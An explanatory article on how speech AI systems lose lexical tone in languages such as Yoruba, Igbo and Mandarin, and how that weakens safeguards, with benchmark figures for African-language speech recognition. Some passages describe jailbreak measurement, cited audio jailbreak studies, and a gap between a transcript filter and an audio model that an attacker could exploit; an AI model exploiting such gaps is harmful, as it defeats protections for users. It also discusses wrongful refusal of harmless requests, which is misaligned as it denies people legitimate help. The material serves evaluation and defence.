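# Safety of Speech-Interface AI Systems in Tonal and Primarily Spoken Languages

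## How a spoken request reaches a safeguard

A speech-interface AI system takes a spoken request and answers it, usually aloud. Examples include phone assistants, automated call-centre agents and the voice mode of a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Most new systems are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue and answer text. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. Most of this training and testing has used written English. People who speak Yoruba, Igbo, Bambara, Thai or Mandarin rely on the same safeguards, but software has to convert their speech into another form before any safeguard can act on it, and the conversion can lose part of the meaning.

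Engineers connect speech to a language model in two main ways. A speech pipeline uses a recogniser to turn the speech into text, which it passes to the language model. An audio-native model takes encoded sound as its input, without a transcript in between. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* covers both, along with a partial hybrid called GPT-Live. The information either design can lose depends a good deal on the language, and above all on how its speakers use pitch.

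### Tone, and languages that people mostly speak

Pitch is how high or low a voice sounds. Its physical counterpart is fundamental frequency, the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close, measured in hertz. English speakers use pitch to mark a question or to stress a word, but "car" means car at any pitch. In a tonal language, pitch distinguishes words that have the same consonants and vowels. Linguists call this use of pitch lexical tone.

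Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, has three level tones (high, mid and low), which differ mainly in pitch height. *Ọkọ̀*, mid then low, means "vehicle". *Ọkọ*, with two mid tones, means "husband", and *ọkọ́*, mid then high, means "hoe". Standard spelling puts a grave accent on a low tone and an acute accent on a high one, and leaves a mid tone unmarked. The dot under the *ọ* marks a different vowel, not a tone. Mandarin has mostly contour tones, which differ in how the pitch moves within the syllable. *Mǎi*, with a low, dipping pitch, means "buy", while *mài*, with a falling pitch, means "sell".

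Neither kind of tone has a fixed frequency. A child's low tone can be much higher than a man's high tone, so a listener or a machine has to compare each syllable with its neighbours and with the speaker's own range. *Automatic Speech Recognition for African Low-Resource Languages* (Imam, Sani and colleagues, 2025) lists tone among the main obstacles to recognising languages such as Yoruba, along with a shortage of transcribed recordings for training a recogniser to distinguish tones.

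A primarily spoken language is one that people use mainly in speech, with little writing or no widely followed spelling. Such a language may or may not be tonal. Bambara, in Mali, is tonal and far more often spoken than written, while Swiss German has no lexical tone and no spelling that everybody follows. Mandarin is tonal but has one of the largest written records in the world.

The Swiss German speaker can switch to typing standard German, but hundreds of millions of adults never learned to read and can't type instead. Imam and colleagues review a 2021 project in which Moussa Doumbouya, Lisa Einstein and Chris Piech used radio archives to develop speech recognition, with the aim of creating a virtual assistant for illiterate users. The same review mentions a recogniser for Twi, a tonal language of Ghana, that was used in rural clinics with 85% satisfaction among clinicians. That figure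 deserves little weight because the review does not give the number of clinicians or make clear which of its references reports the trial, and clinicians, unlike the users in question, can read. Commercial services are much bigger, and more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice or dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), though the company gives no breakdown by language or ability to read.

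### The request in a speech pipeline

Suppose someone in Ibadan wants help selling a car and says *Mo fẹ́ ta ọkọ̀ mi*, "I want to sell my vehicle". The microphone turns the sound into a list of numbers. In the sample program in OpenAI's guide, three seconds of sound become 72,000 numbers.

The recogniser then cuts the list into slices of a few hundredths of a second and estimates which speech sounds each slice might contain. It uses these estimates to produce a transcript, the string of words that best fits both the sound and the patterns of wording in its training data. The language model receives the transcript and writes a reply, and a third program, the speech synthesiser, reads the reply aloud.

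Errors can enter at the recogniser in more than one way. It may leave out the accents and dots and write *Mo fe ta oko mi*. Nothing in that transcript is exactly wrong, but the language model now has to choose between a vehicle, a husband, a hoe and a farm, because *oko* without dots is also the Yoruba word for "farm". Or the recogniser may choose the wrong tone and write *Mo fẹ́ ta ọkọ mi*, which means "I want to sell my husband."

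Context will often prevent this. A sentence about selling is more likely to mention a vehicle than a husband, so a recogniser trained on plenty of Yoruba should choose "vehicle". But the same preference for likely words works against anyone whose request is unusual, and a recogniser trained on little Yoruba has only a weak basis for that preference. Imam and colleagues also list background noise, overlapping voices and informal speech as difficulties, all of which are normal in a market or a clinic.

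Code-switching, the mixing of two languages within one utterance, also causes problems. Ama Branoa Banful, a researcher in Ghana, found that Siri and Google Assistant failed to understand her whenever she switched between English and Twi mid-sentence (Geneva Graduate Institute, *Why AI Still Doesn’t Understand How We Speak*, 2026). This is one person's experience and not a measurement, but people in Ghana commonly mix languages within a sentence.

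The stages after the recogniser never receive the sound, so they cannot check its transcription against what was said. OpenAI says a drawback of its first voice mode, which chained three models together, was that "information could be lost across models".

Safeguards can act at three places in the pipeline. An input filter can classify the transcript before it reaches the language model. The language model can refuse the kinds of request its developers trained it to turn down. An output filter can check the written reply before the synthesiser turns it into sound. OpenAI's guide recommends the chained design to developers who want this control, since they can store the transcript, run policy checks on it, and hold back all speech until the system has an approved answer.

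That is an advantage, but all these safeguards work from the recogniser's text. If that text has the word for "husband" where the speaker said "vehicle", the input filter may flag the request as an attempt to sell a person. If the filter lets it pass, the model may refuse for the same reason. Adding another text filter would not help the person selling the car, since it would start from the same wrong word.

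The standard measure of such mistakes is word error rate. An evaluator compares the recogniser's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the recogniser substituted (S), left out (D, for deletions) or added (I, for insertions). The sum, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript (N), is the rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The Yoruba sentence *Mo fẹ́ ta ọkọ̀ mi* ("I want to sell my vehicle") has five words. A recogniser that writes *ọkọ* ("husband") for *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle") makes one substitution, so its word error rate is 1/5, or 20%. Dropping *mi* ("my") would also give a rate of 20%, although the transcript would still describe somebody selling a vehicle. If the recogniser mistook the sentence for English and wrote six unrelated English words, the rate would be 120%, from five substitutions and one insertion. If the evaluator strips the accents from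 both transcripts before comparing them, the rate for the *ọkọ* transcript falls to 0%. Word error rate is therefore a fair measure of how much a recogniser gets wrong, but it does not reliably indicate whether the errors matter for safety.

### The same request in an audio-native model

In the second design, the microphone produces the same list of numbers, but no recogniser has to turn it into words. An encoder, a neural network trained on sound, converts each short stretch of audio into a set of numbers. The language model processes these sets much as it processes pieces of written words, and generates its answer from them. OpenAI says the model in its Realtime interface "works directly with audio".

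In principle, the falling pitch at the end of *ọkọ̀* can now reach the language model. But the encoder may discard pitch differences that were of little use in its training, and the language model must have been trained on enough Yoruba to connect those differences with meanings. A mishearing can therefore still happen, and it is harder to find. In a pipeline, a Yoruba speaker can see the wrong word in the transcript, while an audio-native model need not produce a transcript.

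A current commercial example is GPT-Live-1, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in July 2026 and opened to outside developers in September. It is full-duplex, so it can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI is moving ChatGPT's users to it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Retire ChatGPT Advanced And Standard Voice Modes From December 11* (2026) reported that the older Standard and Advanced voice modes are due to end on 11 December 2026. Standard mode was the speech pipeline, so ChatGPT's own voice feature will soon stop using that design, though developers can still build pipelines with OpenAI's tools.

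GPT-Live still uses text. A single model handles incoming and outgoing sound, but it can delegate harder work to a text model in the background, and it also supplies transcripts, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The announcement's sample code puts the context of the conversation in a written prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If GPT-Live mistook the vehicle for a husband, the text model would presumably receive the same mistake and have no sound to check it against. The two designs therefore differ less when a request is delegated.

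The safeguards are in roughly the same places as in a pipeline. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in July, describes training the model to respond safely and checking both inputs and outputs during the conversation. When a check flags potentially unsafe content, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in writing or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. Delegated work also passes through a second model with its own safety training.

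The clearest difference is timing. A pipeline can hold back an answer until the output filter has approved all of it. GPT-Live's safeguards can act while the model is already talking, which suits a live conversation, but the user may hear the first words of a bad answer before the safeguards interrupt it. The card also does not specify whether the checks run on the sound, on a transcript or on both. This may matter little for English, but for the Yoruba request it determines whether the input filter can tell the two words apart at all.

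OpenAI says that it optimised GPT-Live for some of the most popular languages in ChatGPT and that users of certain other languages may notice gaps in fluency. It does not name the languages in either group. Internal and external testers attacked the model "across languages", with the surrounding filters switched off to test only the model's own training. OpenAI's card gives no results for any particular language, and few other releases of speech models give any. OpenAI has since added a card for a newer version, GPT-Live-1.1, to its *Deployment safety* page; this section describes the safeguards in the July card.

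### Two ways to fail

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful request through, or by stopping or distorting a harmless one. Refusing to help the car seller is the second kind of failure, and so is giving the seller friendly advice on selling a farm, even though no filter has blocked anything.

The first kind can come from the same pair of words. A speaker might threaten to burn *ọkọ*, a husband, and the recogniser might write *ọkọ̀*, a vehicle. In a pipeline, the language model and the filter both receive the wrong word, so the model won't help with an attack on a person, but a threat that might have called for intervention goes unnoticed. If an audio-native model has an input filter that works from a separate transcript, the model may have the right word while the filter has the wrong one. The filter then passes a request that the model interprets correctly, and protection depends on the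 model's own refusal and any checks on its output. This can happen by accident, but an attacker who discovered such a gap could exploit it.

Researchers usually measure the first kind of failure with a set of harmful requests. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and the jailbreak success rate is the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. Safety papers often call this the "attack success rate" and shorten it to ASR, which in speech research stands for automatic speech recognition. In a refusal, the model declines the request. In a deflection, the model neither refuses nor complies, usually because it did not understand. For example, a model asked in Igbo how to make a weapon might reply with a remark about farming or ask the speaker to repeat the question.

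How an evaluator counts deflections matters a lot in languages that models handle poorly. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in Igbo, complies with 12, refuses 58 and deflects 30 because it doesn't understand them. Its jailbreak success rate is 12%, but reporting that it was safe 88% of the time would be misleading, because no safeguard acted in the 30 deflections. If the next version understands Igbo better, it will refuse or comply with most of those 30 requests, so the jailbreak success rate could rise because the model improved. The original rate doesn't show how many of the 30 would go each way.

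A low jailbreak success rate also doesn't measure the second kind of failure. A system that refused every request in Yoruba would have a jailbreak success rate of 0%. To detect this failure, an evaluator also needs a set of harmless requests, preferably recordings of real speakers, and has to count how many the system refuses and how many it answers as though the speaker had said something else. The evaluations in the July card for GPT-Live-1 cover disallowed content, using test cases that OpenAI chose because its earlier voice models had handled them badly or seemed likely to, so they would probably not detect the refusal of a Yoruba speaker who only wanted to sell a car.

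## How tone is kept or lost inside speech models

The falling pitch at the end of *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle") can disappear at three points before it reaches a language model or a filter. The encoder may fail to represent it. Some models then pass the encoder's output through a quantiser, which replaces it with codes from a limited set, and a low tone may get the same code as a mid one. A recogniser may also leave the accent out of its transcript or write the wrong one. Measurements, mostly from Mandarin and Yoruba, suggest that encoders lose much less tonal information than quantisers and recognisers do.

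### What the encoder keeps

The encoders in these studies mostly learn from recordings without transcripts. Developers hide short stretches of sound, and the network learns to predict what belongs in the gaps. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, two widely used designs, turn each second of speech into about fifty lists of several hundred numbers each. Researchers call each list a latent. Latents are continuous, meaning that each number can take any value within its range, so a small difference in pitch can survive as a small difference in the numbers.

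Sun, McIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Prosodic ABX*, tested whether speech encoders preserve tone. Each comparison used one speaker's recordings of a Mandarin syllable in two different tones, and a second speaker's recording of the same syllable in one of those tones. An encoder passes if its latents for the second speaker's recording are closer to those for the recording with the same tone than to those for the other. Guessing would fail half the time. The best of 17 encoders failed on 5% of comparisons, and native listeners, who heard a sample of the recordings, failed on 2%.

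A speech encoder can preserve tone without having been trained on a tonal language. Gogoi, Kalita and colleagues (2025), in *Tone recognition in low-resource languages of North-East India*, trained simple classifiers to identify a syllable's tone from an encoder's latents. They scored the classifiers by F1, which combines the share of a classifier's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. For Mizo, which has four tones, the F1 was 81% with an encoder trained only on English and 88% with one trained on 10,000 hours of Mandarin.

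Dialects were a bigger problem. The best F1 for Angami, another of the languages, fell from 61% to 38% when the classifier was tested on a dialect missing from its training data. For Ao, it fell from 75% to 48%. The same could well happen in Yoruba, since speakers of the Ìgbòmina dialect lower some high tones to mid.

There is also some doubt about how well encoders organise the tones they represent. A Mandarin low tone starts higher than usual after a high tone, which makes it more like a falling tone. Listeners adjust for this without noticing. In *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026) created a series of syllables that changed in 14 steps from a falling tone to a low one, and placed them after different tones. The latents of an encoder trained only on untranscribed Mandarin showed no sign of the listeners' adjustment.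 An encoder with further training on transcribed speech showed a weak adjustment that was not very humanlike.

This is consistent with the 5% error rate, which comes from syllables cut out of the surrounding speech. Sun and colleagues also tried leaving that speech in place, though only for Japanese, where pitch patterns can distinguish words. This lowered the error rate by about nine percentage points for a typical encoder. Context evidently helps encoders tell pitch patterns apart, even if they don't correct for a neighbouring tone as a listener would.

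### Why quantisation favours vowels and consonants

A text model works with a fixed vocabulary, so many developers reduce the latents to discrete speech units, a limited set of codes that the model can process like pieces of written words. The usual method is K-means clustering. The developer chooses the number of codes, K, and the algorithm places K centres among the latents. It assigns each latent to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the latents assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the centres settle. The system then replaces each latent with the code of its nearest centre.

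K-means tries to make the total squared distance between the latents and their centres small:

total error = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

Here x is a latent and c(x) is its nearest centre. The formula weights differences by their numerical size, not by their effect on meaning, so a small difference counts for little even if it distinguishes the word for "vehicle" from the word for "husband".

In a simplified example, each latent has two entries. The first is 0 for the vowel *a* and 10 for the vowel *i*, and the second is 0 for a low tone and 2 for a high tone. That makes four combinations, but K is 2, so there are only two codes. If the codes separate the vowels, every latent is 1 away from its centre, for a squared error of 1. If they separate the tones, every latent is 5 away, for a squared error of 25. Separating the vowels gives a much smaller error, but it also gives low *a* and high *a* the same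 code.

Four codes would solve the problem in this example. But real latents also vary with the speaker, neighbouring sounds and other factors, and k-means assigns codes to the larger differences before it separates tones. It also treats each latent separately, although a tone unfolds over a whole vowel. A rising tone and a falling tone pass through the same pitches, so a single moment may not distinguish them.

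In *Lexical Tone is Hard to Quantize*, Osakuade and King (2026) measured the loss using 170 hours of Mandarin from 400 speakers and 93 hours of Yoruba from one speaker. One encoder had been trained on Mandarin speech and the other on many African languages, including Yoruba. They kept the encoders fixed and changed only the quantiser, so any difference in the results had to come from quantisation. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify each vowel and its tone. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1, and every quantiser in the table has 500 codes in total.

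| Representation | Mandarin vowel | Mandarin tone | Yoruba vowel | Yoruba tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous latents | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| K-means | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Residual K-means, two rounds | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Neural residual quantiser, four levels | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

K-means quantisation barely changed the vowel scores, but it lowered the tone scores by 24 points in Mandarin and 15 in Yoruba. Osakuade and King suggest that Mandarin tones are more sensitive to quantisation because their pitch moves within the syllable, and another of their results supports this. When they averaged the latents over each vowel before clustering, which removes the movement, the Mandarin tone score dropped to 0.57 while the Yoruba score stayed at 0.76. But the Yoruba data have only one speaker, so the test didn't require the quantiser to separate, for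 example, a child's low tone from a man's high tone. With 400 Yoruba speakers, the loss might have been as large as in Mandarin.

Increasing the number of codes from 1,000 to 5,000 raised the Mandarin tone score only from 0.80 to 0.87, and even 10,000 codes left it below the score of the continuous latents. The language model would also have to learn all those codes, and developers prefer a small vocabulary.

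Even these figures may overstate how well discrete units preserve tone. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Do Discrete Self-Supervised Representations of Speech Capture Tone Distinctions?* (Osakuade and King, 2024), reported tone scores of only 0.49 for Mandarin and 0.52 for Yoruba after K-means. It used 200 codes and a different encoder for Yoruba, which may partly explain the lower scores. It also gave the probes the codes themselves, whereas the 2026 probes received the position of each code's centre, which shows which codes are similar. A language model that uses discrete units also starts from the codes alone, but it has far more data from which to learn what they mean.

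### Getting some of the tone back

Residual quantisation encodes the large differences first and then what remains. Osakuade and King averaged the latents over each vowel or consonant and ran K-means on the averages with 50 codes, roughly one for each speech sound. They then subtracted the matching centre from every original latent and ran K-means on the remainders with 450 codes.

In the two-entry example, the centre for the vowel *a* is (0, 1). Subtracting it from a low *a* at (0, 0) leaves (0, −1), and subtracting it from a high *a* at (0, 2) leaves (0, 1). The vowel *i* gives the same two remainders. The vowels no longer differ, so tone is now the largest difference and the second round encodes it.

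Removing vowel differences recovered about two fifths of the lost tone score in each language on the real recordings. The size of this gain is also the best evidence that vowel differences had been crowding out tone. The neural residual quantiser, a trained network that encodes the remainder in four stages, did better still for Mandarin but no better than plain K-means for Yoruba.

The two-round method requires the start and end points of each vowel and consonant. Osakuade and King found these with software that matches a recording to its transcript, but many primarily spoken languages have few transcripts. Osakuade and King suggest cutting the speech into fixed-length pieces instead, but they did not test this.

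Probe scores don't measure how often a voice assistant misunderstands people, and Osakuade and King list the lack of a test on a real task as a limitation. An assistant may do better than a probe given one vowel, because it can use the rest of the sentence. It may also do worse, because the probe was trained only to identify tone, with thousands of correct labels, while a language model might never learn to use the same information. As Kirby and colleagues put it, a successful probe shows that the categories are accessible in the latents.

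### Tone in writing

A speech pipeline can avoid discrete units, but it has to represent tone in writing. *Tone in Yoruba ASR* (Olusanya, 2026) lists three Yoruba words that share the letters *igba*: *igbá* (a calabash), *igbà* (the belt a climber uses on a palm tree) and *igba* (two hundred). All three start with a mid tone and end with high, low and mid tones respectively. The marks follow the standard convention, which Akinlabi and Liberman (1995) also use in *On the Phonetic Interpretation of the Yoruba Tonal System*.

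Written Yoruba does not mark mid tone, so a syllable without an accent may have a mid tone or may be missing its accent. A reader who finds *igba* cannot tell whether the writer meant "two hundred" or meant "calabash" and left off the accent. Much Yoruba text online has no accents at all, and a speech recogniser trained on such text learns to omit them too.

Igbo is harder because writers rarely mark its tones. It has high and low tones and a downstepped high, which is slightly lower than the high tone before it (Ikekeonwu 1991, *Igbo*). Manfredi's *Ìgbo Semiscriptalism* compares two scholarly systems for marking tone, which compete with each other and with older habits. One gives each syllable its own tone but leaves an ordinary high unmarked. The other marks only the places where the pitch changes. Ikekeonwu's phonetic transcription leaves low tones unmarked. An unaccented Igbo vowel can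 therefore mean a high tone, a low tone, the same tone as the vowel before it, or that the writer doesn't use accents. A developer who pools Igbo texts from several sources will train the recogniser on all of these conventions at once.

Tests can also confuse tone marks with other marks. Chizoba Obasi recorded 21 clips to test a Meta recogniser that supports more than 1,600 languages, and published the results on the blog chizkidd in 2026. In the clips meant to test tone, the recogniser dropped 61% of the marks by simple count. Obasi also read a sentence in a deliberately flat voice and reports that the recogniser added seven tone marks, apparently based on spelling patterns. But four of the seven marks in the printed transcript are dots under vowels, which don't indicate tone.

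The word list has problems too. Obasi glosses *ákwá*, high then high, as "bridge" and *akwa* spoken with "no tone" as "crying", but linguists usually gloss *ákwá* as "cry". Published lists also disagree about the marks for "egg". The blog post is good evidence that a recogniser can have Igbo on its list of languages and still handle its accents badly. Its percentages are much less reliable because they come from one speaker.

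### Scoring the mistakes

Whether an evaluation detects a lost tone depends on how the evaluator treats accents. Olusanya trained three recognisers on about six hours of Yoruba, once with accented transcripts and once with the accents removed. Without accents, the word error rate of Whisper-small, an OpenAI recogniser, fell from 65.7% to 37.9%, and the error rates of the other two fell by 29 and 35 points. But the task was easier without accents, because *igba* was then the correct spelling of the words for calabash, belt and two hundred.

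The tone error rates need even more careful interpretation. Whisper-small's fell from 32.3% to 4.2% when the accents were removed, but only the 32.3% measures how well it recognised tone. Olusanya's scoring treats an unmarked vowel as mid tone, so in the version without accents, every vowel in the correct transcript counts as mid, and so does almost every vowel the recogniser writes. The remaining errors are mostly missing or extra vowels.

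The error rate also depends on whether it counts words, letters or tones. Suppose a customer says *Mo fẹ́ ra igbá*, "I want to buy a calabash", and the recogniser writes *igba*, "two hundred", instead of *igbá*. One of the four words is wrong, so the word error rate is 25%. One of the ten letters is wrong, so the character error rate is 10% if spaces don't count. One of the five tones is wrong, so the tone error rate is 20%.

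Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026), in *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, use a finer measure, the feature error rate. They describe every speech sound by 24 features, such as whether it is voiced, whether the lips are rounded and whether it has a high tone. Each feature is present, absent or not applicable. A program aligns the recogniser's sounds with the correct ones, and each mismatched pair has a cost between 0 and 1:

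cost = applicable features that differ / all applicable features

feature error rate = sum of the costs / number of sounds in the correct transcript

If thirteen features apply to the last vowel of *igbá*, and the recogniser gets "high tone" and "mid tone" wrong, the error for that vowel is 2/13, or about 0.15. Dividing that by the nine sounds in the customer's sentence, counting *gb* as one, gives a feature error rate below 2%. Chen and colleagues also compute the rate on the tone features alone, as their version of the tone error rate.

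They tested recognisers on English, Yoruba and Uneme, an endangered tonal language of Edo State in Nigeria. The Uneme recordings came from their own fieldwork, about eight hours in all, and no earlier recogniser for the language had been evaluated. These are the results for the encoder and decoder that did best on natural speech, written as fractions, so that 1 means 100%:

| Test speech | Word error | Character error | Feature error | Tone error |
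|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.511 | 0.167 | 0.144 | none |
| Yoruba | 0.788 | 0.305 | 0.151 | 0.372 |
| Uneme, natural | 0.997 | 0.461 | 0.267 | 0.402 |
| Uneme, careful | 1.622 | 0.837 | 0.515 | 0.510 |

An English word error rate above 50% shows that this recogniser was weak and had little training, so the Yoruba row does not indicate the best accuracy available. Comparing the rows is more useful, because the recogniser got the features of English and Yoruba sounds wrong about equally often but made many more word errors in Yoruba, where one wrong accent makes the whole word an error. It also got more than a third of the Yoruba tones wrong while working from continuous latents. Quantisation therefore did not cause these errors, and a recogniser can fail to learn to write tone even when the encoder preserves it.

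The hardest tones for the recogniser were mid in Yoruba and downstep in Uneme, which are both unmarked in the spellings that Chen and colleagues used. They take this as a sign that the recogniser has trouble learning what the absence of a mark means. Dropped accents could produce the same result, since a high-tone vowel without its accent is wrongly written as mid.

For Uneme, Chen and colleagues stress that the recogniser got nearly 74% of the features right although almost every word was wrong. Some word errors are harmless, such as a misplaced space in one transcript that makes two words wrong without changing a sound. The feature score is useful for building the next recogniser but much less reassuring for anyone relying on this one. Any two vowels share many features, so a wrong vowel still gets many of them right, and a string of nearly right sounds may contain no word that a language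 model or a filter can use.

The recogniser did worse on careful speech, with a word error rate of 162%. It had been trained only on natural speech, and here a new speaker repeated some of the Uneme sentences slowly, word by word. The new voice may have contributed to the errors as well as the slow pace. If pace does matter, voice assistants could make more errors when users repeat themselves, because people tend to slow down and speak distinctly after a machine misrecognises what they said.

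### From a wrong tone to a failed safeguard

No published study appears to have measured how often tone errors make a safeguard fail. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a jailbreak test using mixed-language spoken requests, covers English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) links emotionally intense delivery to weaker refusals, but mostly in synthetic English speech, where a change of pitch doesn't produce a different word. The danger to Yoruba or Mandarin speakers is an inference from the losses described above, and many tone errors probably do no harm.

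Many tone errors don't produce another word, and a language model may treat the result as a spelling mistake. When they do, context often shows which word was meant. Osakuade and King's 2024 paper gives the example of *ogun*, which can mean "war", "inheritance", "twenty" or "medicine". If a family asks how to divide its *ogun* fairly, the word probably means "inheritance". Manfredi observes that grammar and context very often make pitch redundant in Igbo, which is why its readers manage without accents. The exceptions include names of people and places, where context gives an outsider little help. Two Igbo towns can have names that are spelled the same and differ only in tone.

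Context helps less when words that differ only in tone fit the same sentences, as Mandarin *mǎi* ("buy") and *mài* ("sell") do. Asking where to buy a prescription medicine is ordinary, but a safeguard might well stop a person who wants to sell one. Mandarin recognisers have plenty of training data and may seldom mistake "buy" for "sell". If one does, its transcript will contain the character for "sell", with no sign that the speaker might have said "buy".

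A wrong mark can therefore be worse than a missing one. Yoruba *igba* without accents could still mean the calabash, whereas *igbà* points the language model to the climber's belt. To recover, the model would have to treat the mark as a possible error and consider similar-sounding words. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tested language models on rhymes, homophones and similar-sounding words in Chinese. The models were excellent at recalling pronunciations but generally could not use that knowledge as flexibly as people do. They probably have less of this knowledge in Yoruba, which has a much smaller written record.

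As in the vehicle and husband examples, a tone error can lead a system to refuse an innocent request or miss a threat. A harmful answer gets through only if the model recovers the intended meaning and the filter misses it. This could happen even when the model receives only a transcript, because a large language model might infer the intended word from context while a small filter classifies the text as written.

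*Minionese* (2026), a study of how models refuse typed requests across many languages, found that safeguards can fail because a model does not form a clear internal representation of the harm in a request. This was common in very low-resource languages, and in languages with non-Latin scripts when the request was spelled in Latin letters. Yoruba written without its accents also leaves out information, so a model might understand such a request well enough to answer it but not well enough to recognise that it should refuse. The parallel with speech is loose, because a transliterated word is still the right word, while a tone error may turn it into a different one.

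## How accurately African languages are transcribed

A recogniser can get tones wrong, confuse consonants, drop words, run two words together or write a sentence that nobody spoke. Word error rate does not distinguish these errors, but researchers report it for almost every recogniser, so it allows the broadest comparison. In 2026 tests, the best systems got about 7% of words wrong in unscripted Swahili and 27% in unscripted Yoruba. Most publicly downloadable recognisers got nearly every word wrong in a typical African language.

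### The best open recognisers and the rest

*PazaBench*, a 2026 study by Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues at Microsoft Research Africa in Nairobi, tested 52 downloadable models on 39 African languages. It used almost 200,000 recordings from six public collections.

Eleven of the 52 models had median word error rates between 32% and 54%, while the other 41 had medians of 96% or more. Nine of the eleven belong to Omnilingual ASR, a family from Meta that covers more than 1,600 languages. The other two belong to MMS, an older Meta family, and both had a median of 52%. Every version of OpenAI's Whisper in the test was among the 41 models with the highest error rates.

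Two versions of the largest Omnilingual model had the best medians, 32% and 34%. Each did worse than its median on about half of the languages.

*PazaBench* also reports a median word error rate of 98.9% for the Niger-Congo family, which includes Yoruba, Igbo, Swahili and Zulu, and 100% for the Afroasiatic family, which includes Amharic, Hausa and Somali. These medians don't show the best accuracy available in those languages, because they pool all 52 models, including 19 that developers trained only on English. Muchai and colleagues repeated their statistical tests without the 19, and their conclusions held. Family medians without those models still wouldn't show the best available accuracy, since 22 of the remaining 33 models also have medians of 96% or more. The medians are more useful as a warning to developers who pick a well-known open recogniser without testing it in the language they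 need.

### Unscripted speech

Many of the recordings in *PazaBench* are of people reading sentences aloud, which is not how anyone talks to a voice assistant. Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriVox-v2*, used about 180 hours of unscripted speech from conversations, interviews and podcasts. They also included two commercial systems: Sahara-v2, a recogniser built for African languages, and Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that accepts sound. These are some of the word error rates, in percent:

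| | Sahara-v2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Omnilingual (largest tested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 languages | 23.8 | 32.1 | 32.2 |
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| Swahili | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Yoruba | 27.1 | 29.6 | 36.1 |
| Hausa | 28.5 | 26.9 | 50.2 |
| Igbo | 28.7 | 42.5 | 45.9 |
| Luganda | 39.3 | 31.5 | 42.2 |

The Omnilingual model here is a faster type than the one that led *PazaBench*, and somewhat less accurate.

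All three authors work for Intron Health, which makes Sahara-v2. They disclose this and say they tested every model under identical conditions, but the way they removed bad recordings and faulty transcripts may have favored their own product. They listened to clips on which their best-performing model, presumably Sahara-v2, had an unusually high error rate, and removed the bad ones. A faulty clip that raised only Gemini's error rate would have stayed in the test.

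A later test from the same company is also a reason for caution. For *AfriSwitch*, Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026) collected 61 hours of speech from YouTube videos and podcasts in which people mix an African language with English. Sahara-v2 now had the worst average error rate of the five systems tested, at 59.9%. Its successor, Sahara V2.5, had the best, at 35.9%, ahead of the more accurate type of Omnilingual model (51.5%) and Gemini 3.6 (55.1%).

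Sahara-v2's lead on conversational speech didn't carry over to mixed speech. Its word error rate in Yoruba was 89.7% in *AfriSwitch*, more than three times its rate in *AfriVox-v2*. Scoring may explain part of the increase, because *AfriSwitch* counts missing accents as errors. But it can't explain all of the poor results, because Sahara-v2 also had error rates of 90% in Luganda and 81% in Zulu, and ordinary spelling in those languages doesn't mark tone.

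Even the *AfriSwitch* figures are probably optimistic, because Ashungafac and colleagues told every system the main language of each recording. A voice assistant often has to identify the language itself.

### Why the error rates differ

The obvious explanation is the amount of training data. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, measured its effect in 13 languages. They took four models that had already learned from large multilingual collections and fine-tuned them, which means training them further, on between 1 and 400 hours of transcribed speech in one language. These are the word error rates, in percent, for one of the models, W2v-BERT:

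| Hours of training | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa | 27.8 | 11.0 | 7.1 | – | – | – |
| Swahili | 32.4 | 28.9 | 24.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 | 18.5 |
| Akan | 45.6 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 | – | – |
| Ewe | 47.9 | 35.4 | 34.1 | 32.2 | – | – |

The first ten hours made a large difference in most of these languages, and gains usually slowed after about fifty. In Akan and Ewe, two tonal languages of West Africa, the model stopped improving at around 30%. Tone can't be the whole reason, because Xhosa is also tonal, although its spelling leaves tone out. The Xhosa recordings are read aloud, while the Akan ones are conversational.

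Written text can help as much as recordings. Nahabwe and colleagues also used nine million words of Luganda text to build a simple model of which words tend to follow one another. Adding it to W2v-BERT trained on 100 hours of speech cut the word error rate from 41.8% to 19.0%. Training on another 100 hours of speech without the text model reduced the rate only to 39.8%. Languages that people rarely write have less text available, and unsuitable text can increase errors. In Bemba, a Zambian language, a text model raised another recogniser's error rate from 42.5% to 58.5%, probably because the texts were too unlike the recorded conversations.

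DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, estimate that an hour of recorded speech costs more than $100 to $150 even in the best case, and that most recognisers need several hundred hours to be of practical use. At those prices, 300 hours would cost at least $30,000 to $45,000 per language. They also tested a cheaper method, in which a language model writes sentences and a speech synthesiser reads them. A Hausa recogniser trained on 250 real and 250 synthetic hours matched one trained on 500 real hours, and the synthetic speech cost less than 1% as much to make. The benefits were smaller and less consistent in two languages with fewer than 40 hours of real speech, which need the extra data more.

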